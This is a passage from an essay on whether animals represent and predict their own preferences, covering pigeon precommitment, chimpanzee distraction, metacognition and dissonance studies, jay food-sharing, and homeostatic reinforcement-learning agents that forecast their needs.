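An animal's preferences can change even when its hunger and the food on offer stay the same. It may prefer the better of two rewards when both are far off, then switch to the worse one when that one is about to arrive and the better one is still some time away. People's preferences change in the same way. In Thom and Clayton's example, many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would take $100 in a year over $50 in six months. The second choice is the first with both payments delayed by six months, so people who answer this way can expect to change their minds when the $50 falls due.

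Someone who expects to change their mind can give up an option beforehand so that they cannot choose it later. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a student who goes to the library to work on a term paper, away from friends and television. If she thought she would still prefer writing once she was at home, she would have no need to go. Giving up an option only makes sense for someone who might later use it in a way they now oppose. An animal that gives one up therefore seems to have predicted its own later choice and disagreed with that choice, which would put the animal at level three.

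### Pigeons that removed a temptation

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds after a 4-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options. One led, after a delay of T seconds, to the original choice. The other led, after the same delay, to the larger reward only. When T was short, the pigeons chose the option that kept both rewards available. When T was long, they committed themselves to the larger reward.

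In an experiment George Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate reward or leave it alone and get a larger reward later. Most of the ten birds pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. Before this choice, they could commit themselves to waiting by pecking a key of a different colour, which stopped the small reward from becoming available. Three of the ten did so consistently and got the larger reward. These three left the early key alone when pecking it did not remove the small reward, so they weren't simply attracted to its colour. Ainslie, in *Annotated Bibliography*, describes the birds that learned this as "motivated to forestall their own future behavior".

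In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) later measured the change in preference directly. Six pigeons chose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a delay and 4 seconds of access after a delay 4 seconds longer. Each trial lasted a minute whatever the bird chose, so taking the smaller reward did not bring the next trial sooner. When the smaller reward was available almost at once, all six birds preferred it. As the experimenters lengthened both delays, every bird switched to the larger reward before the shorter delay reached 8 seconds.

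When the small reward became immediate again, four birds went back to it and two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, long enough that those two could have formed a habit of pecking the key for the larger reward, so their choices are not clear evidence of self-control.

### Why preference reverses with distance

A simple formula for how rewards lose value with delay produces this reversal. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is

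V = A / (1 + kD)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay, and *k* sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose *k* is 1 per second, the small reward is 2 units, and the large one is 4 units and arrives 4 seconds later.

| | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward available at once | 2 / (1 + 0) = 2 | 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8 |
| Both rewards 10 seconds further off | 2 / (1 + 10) = 0.18 | 4 / (1 + 14) = 0.27 |

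The extra 10 seconds divide the value of the small reward by 11 but the value of the large one by only 3. The preference switches when the small reward is 3 seconds away, because both rewards are then worth 0.5.

Some ways of discounting don't have this effect. If rewards lost half their value every 2 seconds, the small reward would be worth 2 and the large one 1. Moving both 10 seconds further off would divide each value by 32, so the bird would still prefer the small reward. The bird would be just as impatient, but its preference would never reverse, so it would have no reason to commit itself.

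### Committing without a forecast

Hyperbolic discounting explains why a pigeon's preference changes, but the pigeon can commit itself without representing that change. Suppose a bird with the values in the table faces Rachlin and Green's earlier choice, with T at 10 seconds, and has tried both options many times. After choosing the open option, it has always received 2 units of grain 10 seconds later, because it always took the small reward. After choosing the binding option, it has always received 4 units 14 seconds later. If it has learned only these amounts and delays, it values the open option at 0.18 and the binding one at 0.27, so it commits itself.

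The bird's later peck is one of the steps that lead from the open option to 2 units of grain, but the bird doesn't have to represent that peck as a choice it will make. It would learn the same values if a machine always delivered the small reward after the open option. The formula also predicts the bird's choice correctly when T is short. When T is 1 second, the open option is worth 1 and the binding one 0.67, so the bird keeps both rewards available and then takes the small one.

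A bird that planned ahead without a model of its own preferences would do worse. Ten seconds before the rewards, it prefers the larger one. If it assumes that this preference will last, it expects to choose the larger reward under either option, so it values both options at 0.27 and has no reason to commit itself. To make the right choice by planning, it would have to predict that it will later choose the smaller reward. A bird that has learned from experience where each option leads doesn't need this prediction.

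So the pigeons' commitment is weak evidence of a preference self-model. Their behaviour requires only level one, a preference that depends on delay, and ordinary learning about what follows each peck. Ainslie's description of birds forestalling their own behaviour accurately describes what their pecks achieved, but it doesn't show that the birds expected to give in. The seven birds that never learned to use the early key may not have connected it with an option that failed to appear later, so their failure doesn't show that pigeons cannot foresee their own choices.

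Ainslie also notes that hyperbolic discounting makes people relate to their future selves somewhat as they relate to other people. A bird might predict that it will take the small reward in the same way it predicts that a rival will steal its food, without recognising itself as the one that will peck. That would still be level three, because the bird would be using a prediction of its own choice.

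An animal can also commit itself to a choice without making the alternative impossible. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose an option that meant they would be punished if they later took the smaller, sooner reward. They chose it more often as the delay before the later choice increased. Unlike Rachlin and Green's birds, they could still take the smaller reward after committing themselves, and occasionally they did, despite the heavy punishment.

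Those lapses could help test for self-knowledge. A pigeon that almost always waits once it faces punishment gains from choosing the punished path, but one that often gives in anyway would do better to avoid it, because it ends up with both the small reward and the punishment. If the birds that the threat worked best on also chose the path most often, their choices would be sensitive to their own weakness. They could still have learned this from being punished, so experimenters would need to look at what the birds chose before they had much experience of the path.

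### Chimpanzees that played while they waited

Ainslie counts physical devices that remove an option as one kind of precommitment. Another is controlling one's attention to avoid taking in information about a tempting reward. A chimpanzee that cannot arrange for food to be removed could still distract itself from it.

Evans and Beran tested this in 2007 with four chimpanzees. Englund and Beran describe the procedure, in which food slowly accumulated in an apparatus. A chimpanzee could take the food whenever it liked, but this stopped any more from arriving, so it got more by waiting. There were three conditions:

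1. The food accumulated within reach, and the chimpanzee had nothing to play with.
2. The food accumulated within reach, and the chimpanzee had toys, magazines and other objects.
3. The chimpanzee had the same kinds of objects, but the food was out of reach until the end.

The chimpanzees waited longer in the second condition than in the first, but the toys may have caught their attention without any effort on their part to distract themselves. To test this, the experimenters ran a third condition in which the chimpanzees could see the food accumulating but could not take it early. The amount of food and the time it took to arrive matched a trial from the second condition, but waiting depended on self-restraint only in the second. Three of the four chimpanzees used the toys more when they had to restrain themselves.

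Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees had some awareness of how likely they were to fail and used the toys to compensate. If so, they were predicting their own choices and acting to change them. The matched timing makes it unlikely that they played more simply because they had longer to play or more food to look at.

But the comparison doesn't rule out that the chimpanzees had simply learned to play while they waited. A chimpanzee that happened to pick up a toy while the food was within reach was likely to wait longer and get more to eat, which would have rewarded playing. When the food was out of reach, playing didn't affect how much the chimpanzee got, so nothing reinforced the habit. After enough trials, a chimpanzee could come to play more when the food was within reach, without having any idea that it was impulsive.

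The conflict between grabbing and waiting could also make the animal restless. Out-of-reach food may be frustrating, but the animal doesn't have to stop itself from grabbing it. The animal might play with the toys because it is restless, and the longer wait would then be a side effect.

Researchers could separate these explanations by offering the toys before the food appears. The chimpanzee would first learn, with no toys in either room, that a blue door leads to food within reach and a yellow door to food out of reach. Then, outside the doors, it would have to give up a piece of fruit to take a toy with it. A chimpanzee that expected to struggle would have more reason to trade fruit for a toy at the blue door than at the yellow one. Restlessness could not explain the choice, because the chimpanzee would not yet be near the food, and on the first trial it would never have been rewarded for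 taking a toy into the room.

In a 2018 study by Beran and William Hopkins, which Englund and Beran also cite, chimpanzees could opt in or out of a task that required waiting. Those with the highest general cognitive ability were the best at deciding when to opt in. Englund and Beran take this to suggest that these chimpanzees have some awareness of how impulsive they are likely to be on a particular trial. However, chimpanzees that are generally better at learning would also learn faster which waits had been worthwhile before, so the correlation with cognitive ability does not favour self-knowledge over learning.

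### Commitment that follows an animal's own lapses

An animal that knows how impulsive it is should commit itself when it is likely to give in, and stay free to choose when it is not. Suppose the large reward is worth 4 and the small one 2, both are far enough off that a few seconds' difference hardly matters, and committing reduces the reward by 0.5. Committing then gives the animal 3.5. If it stays free and holds out for the large reward on 90 per cent of trials, it gets an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, so it should not commit. If it holds out on only 40 per cent, it gets an average of 2.8, so it should commit.

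The choice has to depend on the animal's own record rather than on how tempting most animals find the food. One chimpanzee might nearly always hold out when the food is grapes but give in when it is bananas, while another does the reverse. The first should commit itself with bananas and the second with grapes. A general rule, such as committing whenever food is within reach, would not produce this pattern.

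Research on confidence offers a model for such a test. In an experiment that Englund and Beran review, chimpanzees answered questions on a computer and could collect a reward only if they reached a dispenser in another area in time. They were more likely to set off before getting feedback when their answer was correct than when it was wrong. The experimenters could compare whether each chimpanzee left early with whether it had answered correctly on that trial. For impulsiveness, the corresponding measure is how often the animal gives in on matched trials when it has no way to commit itself.

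Comparing animals with one another is riskier. *Time perception and patience* reports that a European starling's precision in timing intervals predicts how impulsively it chooses between one food pellet after 3 seconds and two after 8 seconds. If a bird's sense of time affects how often it gives in, it might also affect how the bird values an option that commits it to waiting. How often birds give in could then correlate with how much they value commitment, even if none of them knew anything about its own lapses. Comparing the same animal's choices across different foods at the same delays largely avoids this problem.

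*Restricting Temptations*, a study of people, suggests a further check. In one task, participants could commit themselves to waiting for a larger reward by removing the smaller, sooner one. In another, they could choose to wait but change their minds at any time during the delay. An animal that expects to give in has a reason to choose the binding option, and to give up more for it, whereas one that merely likes the larger reward, or the signal for it, could choose a non-binding option just as readily.

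Learning from rewards is still the hardest explanation to rule out, because each lapse also teaches the animal that it got less food when it left itself free to give in. The experimenter could pair each chimpanzee with a partner that never had the chance to give in. Whenever the first chimpanzee took its bananas early, a machine would end the partner's wait at the same moment and give it the same small reward. Both animals would then have had equally disappointing experiences with bananas, one because it gave in and the other because the machine cut its wait short. The experimenter would then use another food to teach both animals that a green light means the machine will not end a wait early, and that a lever commits them to waiting.

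When the green light first appeared with bananas, the partner would have no reason to give anything up for the lever, because the machine that had cut its waits short would be off. The first chimpanzee would still have a reason, because the light would not change its own tendency to give in. If the two animals had learned only that bananas lead to small rewards, they should choose alike. The experimenter would need to test many such pairs, and swap the foods and roles between them, to avoid mistaking one animal's quirk for self-knowledge.

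Carrion crows and ravens, like chimpanzees, are candidates for this kind of test. Thom and Clayton cite an experiment in which the birds waited up to 320 seconds to exchange a food for one they preferred. During a wait that long, a bird could change its mind and an experimenter could see when it did.

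## Whether animals represent wants as their own or as another's

A crow could expect its later self to grab a worse food without treating that choice as its own, much as it expects a rival to steal from it. At level four, it would represent the want as its own. Psychologists have looked for self-knowledge mostly by testing whether animals know when they are unsure, but they have also tested whether an animal can distinguish its own wants from a partner's.

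### Opting out of a hard question

Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes an early test by the psychologist David Smith. Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to swim to one lever after a low-pitched sound and to another after a high-pitched one, and rewarded each correct answer with a fish. Some sounds were hard to tell apart, so Smith added a third lever that started an easier trial. Natua learned to press it only when the sound was difficult, and the longer he wavered between the first two levers, the more likely he was to choose the third.

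Macaques behave similarly with pictures. They judge, for example, which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a delay, and choosing a third symbol skips to the next trial. Most macaques choose that symbol more often as the judgement gets harder. In another test, they answer and then bet on whether they were right. The risky bet earns a large treat if they were and nothing if they weren't, while the safe bet always earns a small treat. They choose the risky bet more often after a right answer.

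Smith concluded that Natua must have recognised that he didn't know the answer, and so must have been reflecting on his own knowledge. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that the animals make flexible decisions, but think that they only need to weigh up risks. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then

value of answering = *p* × reward − (1 − *p*) × cost of the pause

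Suppose that the reward is worth 1 to a macaque, the pause is worth −2, and opting out is worth −0.2 because it brings no food (the numbers are invented). With an easy pair of lines, the macaque's chance of answering correctly, *p*, is 0.95, so answering is worth 0.85. With a pair it cannot tell apart, *p* is 0.5 and answering is worth −0.5, so the macaque opts out. This choice requires it to expect a bad result from answering, but not to represent its own doubt.

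Their account also explains some puzzling results from capuchins. At first the monkeys made no sensible use of the opt-out symbol, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. If the pause counts as only −1 for a capuchin, guessing between two answers is worth 0, which is better than opting out. With six possible answers, a guess succeeds one time in six and is worth −0.67, so the capuchin should opt out. When Michael Beran and others gave capuchins a task with six items, they did begin to opt out on difficult trials, and the four extra items are unlikely to have given them insight into their own minds.

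People show much the same pattern as macaques, and say they opted out because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are so used to explaining behaviour that they would say this afterwards even if awareness of doubt had played no part in the choice. In a study with Nicholson and others, they gave autistic adults and a matched group without autism an opt-out task and a confidence-rating task. The correlation between performance on the two tasks was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults were as good as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. This could mean that opting out doesn't draw on self-knowledge, although a weak correlation can also arise when a task measures differences between people poorly. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge there might be a separate, wordless form of metacognition, but see little reason to believe in it.

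Carruthers and Williams treat tests of memory and searching in the same way. Monkeys decline a memory test more often after a long wait, but this only requires a monkey to respond differently depending on whether it has the picture in mind. Monkeys that don't know which of two places holds food will look before choosing. They attribute this to something like curiosity, a motivation directed at a question about the world, such as where the food is. Missing information triggers the motivation, which lasts until the animal finds an answer, but the animal doesn't have to represent its own ignorance.

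Natua's wavering may have another explanation. *Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that animals and people rarely, if ever, need to represent their own mental states to act flexibly, because they can track their own behaviour instead. A dolphin that has just swum back and forth between two levers could use that movement as a cue for the third, just as it might use a light.

### Being sure of a sound and being sure of a want

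Even if Smith was right that Natua knew he was unsure, Natua's doubt was about whether a sound was high or low. He presumably had no doubt that he wanted the fish. The shopper, by contrast, may be certain that a parcel contains lamb but unsure whether she will feel like lamb tomorrow.

An experimenter could adapt the opt-out test to wants by having an animal choose today between two foods for tomorrow, with the option of taking a dull but reliable food instead. If the animal took the reliable food mainly when its choices the next day proved hard to predict, it would seem to know how uncertain its own tastes were.

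Carruthers and Williams's account could also explain that result. A food that the animal has enjoyed on some days and refused on others is risky, and the animal could avoid it for that reason, just as a macaque avoids a difficult pair of lines. That could be enough for level three, but it wouldn't be evidence of level four, because the animal could be treating the variation as a fact about the food.

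### Capuchins that devalued what they had rejected

After choosing between two things they like equally, people often rate the rejected one lower than before. Psychologists have traditionally attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having attitudes that conflict with one another or with one's behaviour. To notice a conflict between its liking for a food and its choice, a monkey would have to represent its own preference in some way.

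Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested six capuchins with M&M's. They timed how quickly each monkey went to fetch different colours and picked three, A, B and C, among which it showed no significant preference. The monkey then chose between A and B. If it took A, it then chose ten times between B, the rejected colour, and C. In control sessions, the experimenters blocked one of the two openings, so the monkey could reach only one of the first two sweets.

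After making a choice, the monkeys took C on 60.0 per cent of trials, compared with 38.3 per cent when the experimenters had decided for them. Four-year-old children choosing stickers showed a similar difference, 63.0 per cent against 47.2. The monkeys' 38.3 per cent was reliably below half, so when the experimenters had decided, the monkeys favoured the colour they couldn't reach earlier. Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have thought the experimenter was keeping the better sweet for herself.

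Chen (2008), in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, objected that experiments of this kind assume that researchers can measure preferences perfectly. Suppose that a monkey does rank the three colours, but the differences are too small to show up in how fast it fetches them. There are six possible rankings. If the monkey takes A over B, it must have one of these three:

| Ranking, best first | Choice between B and C |
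|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| C, A, B | C |

If all six rankings were equally likely at the start, these three are equally likely after the first choice. C therefore beats B with probability 2/3. The first choice has only shown that B is not the monkey's favourite, without changing the monkey's preferences.

Since 60 per cent is less than two thirds, hidden rankings could explain the capuchins' preference for C. They less easily explain the difference from the control sessions. In the first control, each monkey received the colour it had chosen two months earlier, so a stable ranking would again favour C two times out of three. In the second, the experimenters decided at random whether the monkey could reach A or B, so C should have won half the time. On average, hidden rankings predict that the monkeys would take C on about 58 per cent of control trials, 8 points less than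 after a choice. The actual difference was 22 points, but much of it came from the monkeys' unexpected liking for the sweet they couldn't reach.

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, designed an experiment to meet Chen's objection. It gave seven capuchins the impression of choosing when their preferences could not affect the outcome:

1. The experimenter showed a monkey two Skittles of different colours and appeared to hide both in a box of wood shavings, but secretly removed one.
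2. The monkey searched the box and found the remaining Skittle.
3. The experimenter took the box away, pretended to pull the other Skittle out of it, and showed it to the monkey.
4. A second experimenter, who didn't know which condition the monkey was in, gave it ten choices between that colour and a new one.

In the control condition, the first experimenter openly put only one Skittle in the box. The monkeys took the new colour on 60 per cent of trials after the apparent choice and on 49 per cent in the control condition. Egan and colleagues report p = 0.055 for 60 per cent against chance and p = 0.03 for the difference between conditions. These values match one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which the 2007 paper used, would give about 0.11 and 0.07. The evidence from children is stronger. Of 48 four-year-olds who picked one of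 two toys from a stocking without looking, 32 then preferred the toy in another stocking, compared with 17 of the 48 who had to take whichever toy was on top.

*Do decisions shape preference?* (2010) found that adults changed their ratings of holiday destinations after a blind choice, but not after a computer chose for them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023) argue in *Does choice change preferences?* that the evidence for such effects still has serious shortcomings. Results in other animals are mixed. In *The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance*, West, Beckman and colleagues (2010) tried a version of the 2007 procedure with seven Old World monkeys, three chimpanzees, six parrots and four black bears. The animals as a whole didn't favour the new food. The primates did when analysed separately, but Chen's objection applies to this design as well.

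Even if choosing does change a monkey's preferences, the monkey may not represent them. It could simply lower the value of anything it passes over. If all three colours start at 1 and the monkey reduces B to 0.9 after taking A (invented numbers), it will then prefer C to B. Egan and colleagues favour explanations that don't require an elaborate idea of oneself. The monkey might instead work out its taste from its behaviour, reasoning that it left B and so cannot like B very much. That would be closer to level four. But the 2010 experiment is evidence against it, because the monkeys devalued a sweet they had merely failed to find, and a blind choice gives no information about what the chooser likes.

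Some related findings have an even simpler explanation. Pigeons prefer food they have worked harder to get, perhaps because a reward seems better after something unpleasant. In *Choice-induced preference*, Eisenreich and Hayden (2017) agree that this contrast can explain many apparent cases of dissonance in animals, but doubt that it is enough to explain what monkeys do.

### Jays that feed their partners

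When one animal feeds another, the two may want different foods, so an experimenter can see whose want determines the choice. Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues tested this in 2013 with male Eurasian jays, which share food with their mates. The female first ate her fill of one food, and the male could then give her more of it or something else. *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021) reports that the males mostly gave their mates foods they hadn't eaten recently. The males did this only if they had watched the female eat, so they were not just reacting to how she behaved when they fed her.

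In a follow-up experiment, Ostojić and colleagues tested how the male's own appetite affected what he fed the female. When both birds wanted the same food, he gave her that food. When they wanted different foods, he tended to favour the one he wanted himself but still took some account of hers. His choices would not have depended on what she had eaten if he assumed she always shared his appetite, or on what he had eaten if he kept the two wants completely separate.

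These males may have represented two wants and partly confused them, but they could have produced the same pattern without representing either. A male could follow a rule that a food is less worth giving after his mate has eaten a lot of it. His own hunger could separately affect which food he picks up. Both influences would then shape his behaviour without him ever comparing what he wanted with what she wanted.

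Jays that store food also have a reason to notice what other birds want, because a bird that watches may steal the food later. In 2017, Ostojić and colleagues reported that jays stored relatively more of a food when the watching bird was already full of it. The effect appeared even when the storing bird hadn't seen the other one eat, so the watching bird's behaviour may have been the cue. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* describes five later attempts to find such effects, three of which involved what the other bird wanted. Most of the analyses included only seven birds.

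In one experiment, a jay could hide nuts in a tray that another bird could see or in one that it couldn't. If the other bird was full of a different food, and therefore still wanted the nuts, the jay should have hidden more of them out of sight. The jays hid a median of 17 per cent of the nuts out of sight in that case and 50 per cent when the other bird was full of the same nuts. This difference was the opposite of the one predicted and was not significant. In a second experiment, the jays had one tray and two kinds of nut, and their choice between the nuts did not depend reliably on which kind the other bird had eaten.

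The researchers then tested whether a transparent barrier, which the 2017 study had not used, was responsible. Without the barrier, peanuts made up a median of 12 per cent of the stores when the watching bird was full of peanuts and 25 per cent when it was full of macadamias, again the reverse of the prediction. With the barrier, the medians were 17 and 10 per cent. Neither difference was significant.

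These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. They used many of the same birds as the earlier studies, but the birds were about five years older, and some kept their nuts and stored them later in their home aviaries. Still, the results make a large effect unlikely. They are weaker evidence about feeding a mate, since a male may pay attention to what his partner wants but ignore what a potential thief wants. None of the five experiments repeated the food-sharing procedure.

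### Whether self-knowledge or mind-reading comes first

Carruthers and Williams think that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the mind-reading ability they use to attribute thoughts and wants to others. A person who notices that she keeps looking at the lamb concludes that she wants it, much as she would conclude that her husband wanted it if she saw him looking at it. On this view, an animal would need some ability to attribute wants before it could represent a want as its own.

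On the opposing view, individuals know their own states first and use them as a model for understanding others. The shopper might work out what her husband wants after a large lunch by imagining that she had eaten it herself. An animal could then represent its own wants before it understood anyone else's, and would tend to misjudge what another animal wants when that animal's state differed from its own.

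On this second view, we would expect the male jays to lean towards the food they wanted themselves, as they did. But this could also happen if a male worked out what his mate wanted without using himself as a model, and his own appetite then affected what he picked up.

To support their view, Carruthers and Williams cite evidence that people can read others' minds from infancy, in much the same way across cultures, whereas metacognition develops late, varies between cultures and is not very accurate even in adults. In their work with Nicholson, people's skill at reading others' minds also helped predict how well they judged their own confidence, but not how well they chose when to opt out. This pattern would be expected if explicit self-knowledge uses the same abilities as reading others' minds.

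The argument from infants is open to the kind of criticism that Carruthers and Williams make of research on monkeys. Infants may respond correctly to what others see or want without representing those states as mental, just as a macaque may respond to a difficult question without representing its doubt. Anyone who accepts the simpler explanation for the macaque needs to rule it out for the infant too. Carruthers and Williams's evidence from adults concerns confidence rather than wants, and people might learn about their wants differently, for instance from feelings of hunger or craving that they cannot observe in anyone else.

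An experiment with jays could help decide between the two views. Suppose a harmless new paste removes a jay's appetite for peanuts but not for other foods. One group of males would eat the paste and discover its effect, while another group ate an inactive paste of the same colour. Each male would then watch his mate eat the active paste for the first time, and choose what to feed her. If only the males in the first group stopped offering peanuts, they would probably be using their own experience to predict what their mates wanted. The experimenter would have to check that the sight of the paste hadn't put those males off peanuts, for example by seeing whether they still ate them.

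The reverse test would start with jays that had only watched other birds eat the paste and then refuse peanuts. Each jay would choose a food to receive after its own first meal of paste. If it avoided peanuts, it would be applying to itself what it had learned from others, as Carruthers and Williams's view would suggest. But to show level four, the jay would also have to distinguish its own want from another bird's, because it might otherwise have learned only that peanuts are unappealing after the paste.

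### Wants, judgements and welfare

Whether an animal can represent its wants as its own matters to some theories of welfare but not to others. On one theory, an animal's life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. A rat can suffer without having any thought about itself, so on this theory its life can go well or badly even if it doesn't reach level four, or even level three.

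Other theories hold that an animal's life goes well when it gets what it wants. That requires level one. A hen that wants to bathe in dust but has only a wire floor is worse off on this view, even if she doesn't know that she wants anything. Predicting her future wants might help her satisfy them, but they can go unsatisfied whether she predicts them or not.

Level four matters if welfare also includes a creature's own judgements about what is good for it. People make such judgements when they say that they are satisfied with their work, or that they would rather risk death than live in severe pain. These judgements are about one's own life, so it is hard to see how an animal that cannot represent its wants as its own could judge that satisfying them would be good for it. It would lack this part of welfare, although it could still suffer or fail to get what it wanted.

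A less demanding version of this theory counts an unpleasant feeling as a judgement that something is bad. Many animals could then make such judgements without thinking about themselves. The anxious pigs that pressed a lever to indicate their state would be making one if they consciously felt their anxiety as unpleasant. This version is much closer to the theory based on pleasure and suffering, because judgement adds less beyond the feeling itself.

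On the stricter version, even level four might not be enough. A jay could represent a want for peanuts as its own without judging that peanuts would be good for it, just as a smoker can recognise a craving for a cigarette and think it would be better not to smoke. Judging how well its life is going as a whole would require still more, since the jay would have to consider many wants together, including ones it did not have at the time.

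## Artificial agents that predict their own needs

A chess program that gets 1 point for winning and 0 for losing values a win tomorrow as much as a win today. It would gain nothing from predicting this preference, because the prediction would always be the same. Most reinforcement-learning agents are like this, because a designer fixes their reward. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) contrasts such agents with living organisms, which have needs and goals from the start.

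These agents also have no reason to commit themselves as the pigeons did. They usually discount future rewards by a constant factor at each step, so their preferences don't reverse.

An agent whose internal state changes may still have little use for a preference self-model. A delivery robot that earns 1 point per parcel may need to predict its battery level to avoid getting stranded. It will be more likely to charge when the battery is low, but only because charging allows more deliveries. Each parcel is still worth 1 point, so a model of how the battery drains is enough. A preference self-model becomes useful when an internal state changes how much outcomes are worth to the agent, and the agent has to choose before the change happens.

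### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to build changing needs into the reward. Their agent has one or more internal levels, such as blood glucose or body temperature. Each has a set point, the level that is best for the body. The agent's drive is its distance from the set points:

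D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the agent's levels together, hᵢ is one of those levels, and h*ᵢ is its set point. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D(H now) − D(H next)

This rule is as fixed as the chess program's, but it makes the same meal worth different amounts at different times. Suppose the agent has a single level with a set point of 10, and a meal adds 3. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. The meal is worth 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 and 16 − 1 = 15 at level 6. At level 10 it is worth 0 − 9 = −9, because it takes the agent past its set point.

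Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, provided that it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent that starved for a month and then recovered would get as much reward as one that had eaten well throughout.

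Agents with this reward can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had evidently been compensating in advance. The simulated agent sees the cue while its temperature is at the set point, and can either warm itself or do nothing. Warming makes the later drop smaller, and the agent learns to choose it over repeated trials.

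The agent starts to warm itself before it is cold. It has stored a high value for doing this after the cue, because it has worked before. Like the jays, the agent seems to act for a future need, but it does so without forecasting that need. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a model that only scales a learned value by the body's present need could not explain this behaviour, because the need does not yet exist when the cue appears.

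They also describe a model-based version of their agent, which uses its present state to value the outcomes it predicts. This is enough for outcome devaluation, but not for storing food.

### A storing agent

Suppose that one of these agents has just eaten and finds a meal that it can store for tomorrow. Its set point is 10, its level is 10 now, and it predicts that its level will be 4 when it recovers the meal. The meal will add 3. If drive is simply the distance from the set point (n and m are both 1), the agent can value the meal in two ways:

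- By its present state: D(10) − D(13) = 0 − 3 = −3
- By its predicted state: D(4) − D(7) = 6 − 3 = +3

The meal would be worth 3 to the agent tomorrow, but the agent stores it only if it bases the decision on its predicted state instead of its present one.

To reproduce the scrub-jay experiment with peanuts and kibble, the agent needs a separate level for each food.

| Food | Level when storing | Level at recovery | Worth by present state | Worth by predicted state |
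|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | 10 | 4 | −3 | +3 |
| Kibble | 4 | 10 | +3 | −3 |

The two ways of valuing food now lead to opposite choices.

The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. In the example with one food, the meal is worth storing whenever tomorrow's level will be below 8.5, so an agent that wrongly predicted 7 would still make the right choice. An agent with no forecast could also pass by always storing food when full. If a machine fed this agent overnight, so that its level was still 10 in the morning, the agent would keep storing food even after learning about the machine.

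A model-free agent could also pass eventually, because repetition would raise the value it stored for this choice towards 2.7, given a discount factor of 0.9 per day. The forecasting agent can choose correctly the first time, as long as it can already predict how its level changes overnight.

### What the agent needs

The calculation has four requirements. Animals may have a counterpart to each, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

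1. A sensed internal state. The agent has to register that its level is 10. Rats that learn to freeze only when hungry show that an animal can use such a state as a cue.
2. A learned model of how that state changes. The agent could predict a level of 4 if it had learned that its level falls by 6 overnight. The squirrel monkeys that came to take less of a food that made them thirsty may have had a model of this kind, though reinforcement could also explain their choices.
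3. A value calculation that accepts a predicted state. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they were short of salt show that a brain can work out an outcome's value in a state the animal has never been in. But the rats were already in that state.
4. A way to keep present need from overriding the prediction. The jays that stored a food they had just eaten their fill of acted against their present appetite, though simple learning can explain this too.

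A brain could meet the third requirement for immediate rewards but not for distant ones. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a model in which an inborn system for evaluating food competes with a slower system that learns values from experience. The inborn system responds at once to changes in bodily need, but it contributes less as the gap between a cue and the food it predicts grows longer. If the model is right, the mechanism that made salt attractive within seconds might contribute almost nothing to a choice about tomorrow's food.

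The worked example can include the fourth requirement if the agent mixes its two valuations, giving a weight of w to its present state and 1 − w to its predicted one. The meal is then worth −3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 6w, so the agent stores it only if w is below 0.5. With w at 0.7, the agent would leave the meal behind even though it predicted its hunger perfectly. The shopper who buys too little after a big lunch may be making this mistake. A failure to store food therefore does not show that an animal cannot foresee its hunger.

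*Computational animal welfare* (Budaev, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2020) goes further than these findings by describing animals as able to forecast the bodily feelings that will follow from their actions. Its examples come from associative learning, goal-directed behaviour and the control of movement, all of which an animal could manage without predicting a want it doesn't yet have.

An agent that forecasts its needs may still mispredict its wants. In eLife's published peer review of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, reviewers objected that people and many animals overeat, take drugs and do other things that upset their bodily balance. Keramati and Gutkin account for overeating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food. As an invented example, suppose a cake adds 3 to the agent's level and has a T of 4. To an agent that is already full, the cake is worth −3 + 4 = +1, so the agent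 eats it. If the agent had predicted its level correctly but left out T, it would have expected to refuse the cake. A preference self-model has to include wants of this kind as well as those that serve the body.

### Agents that react to their needs

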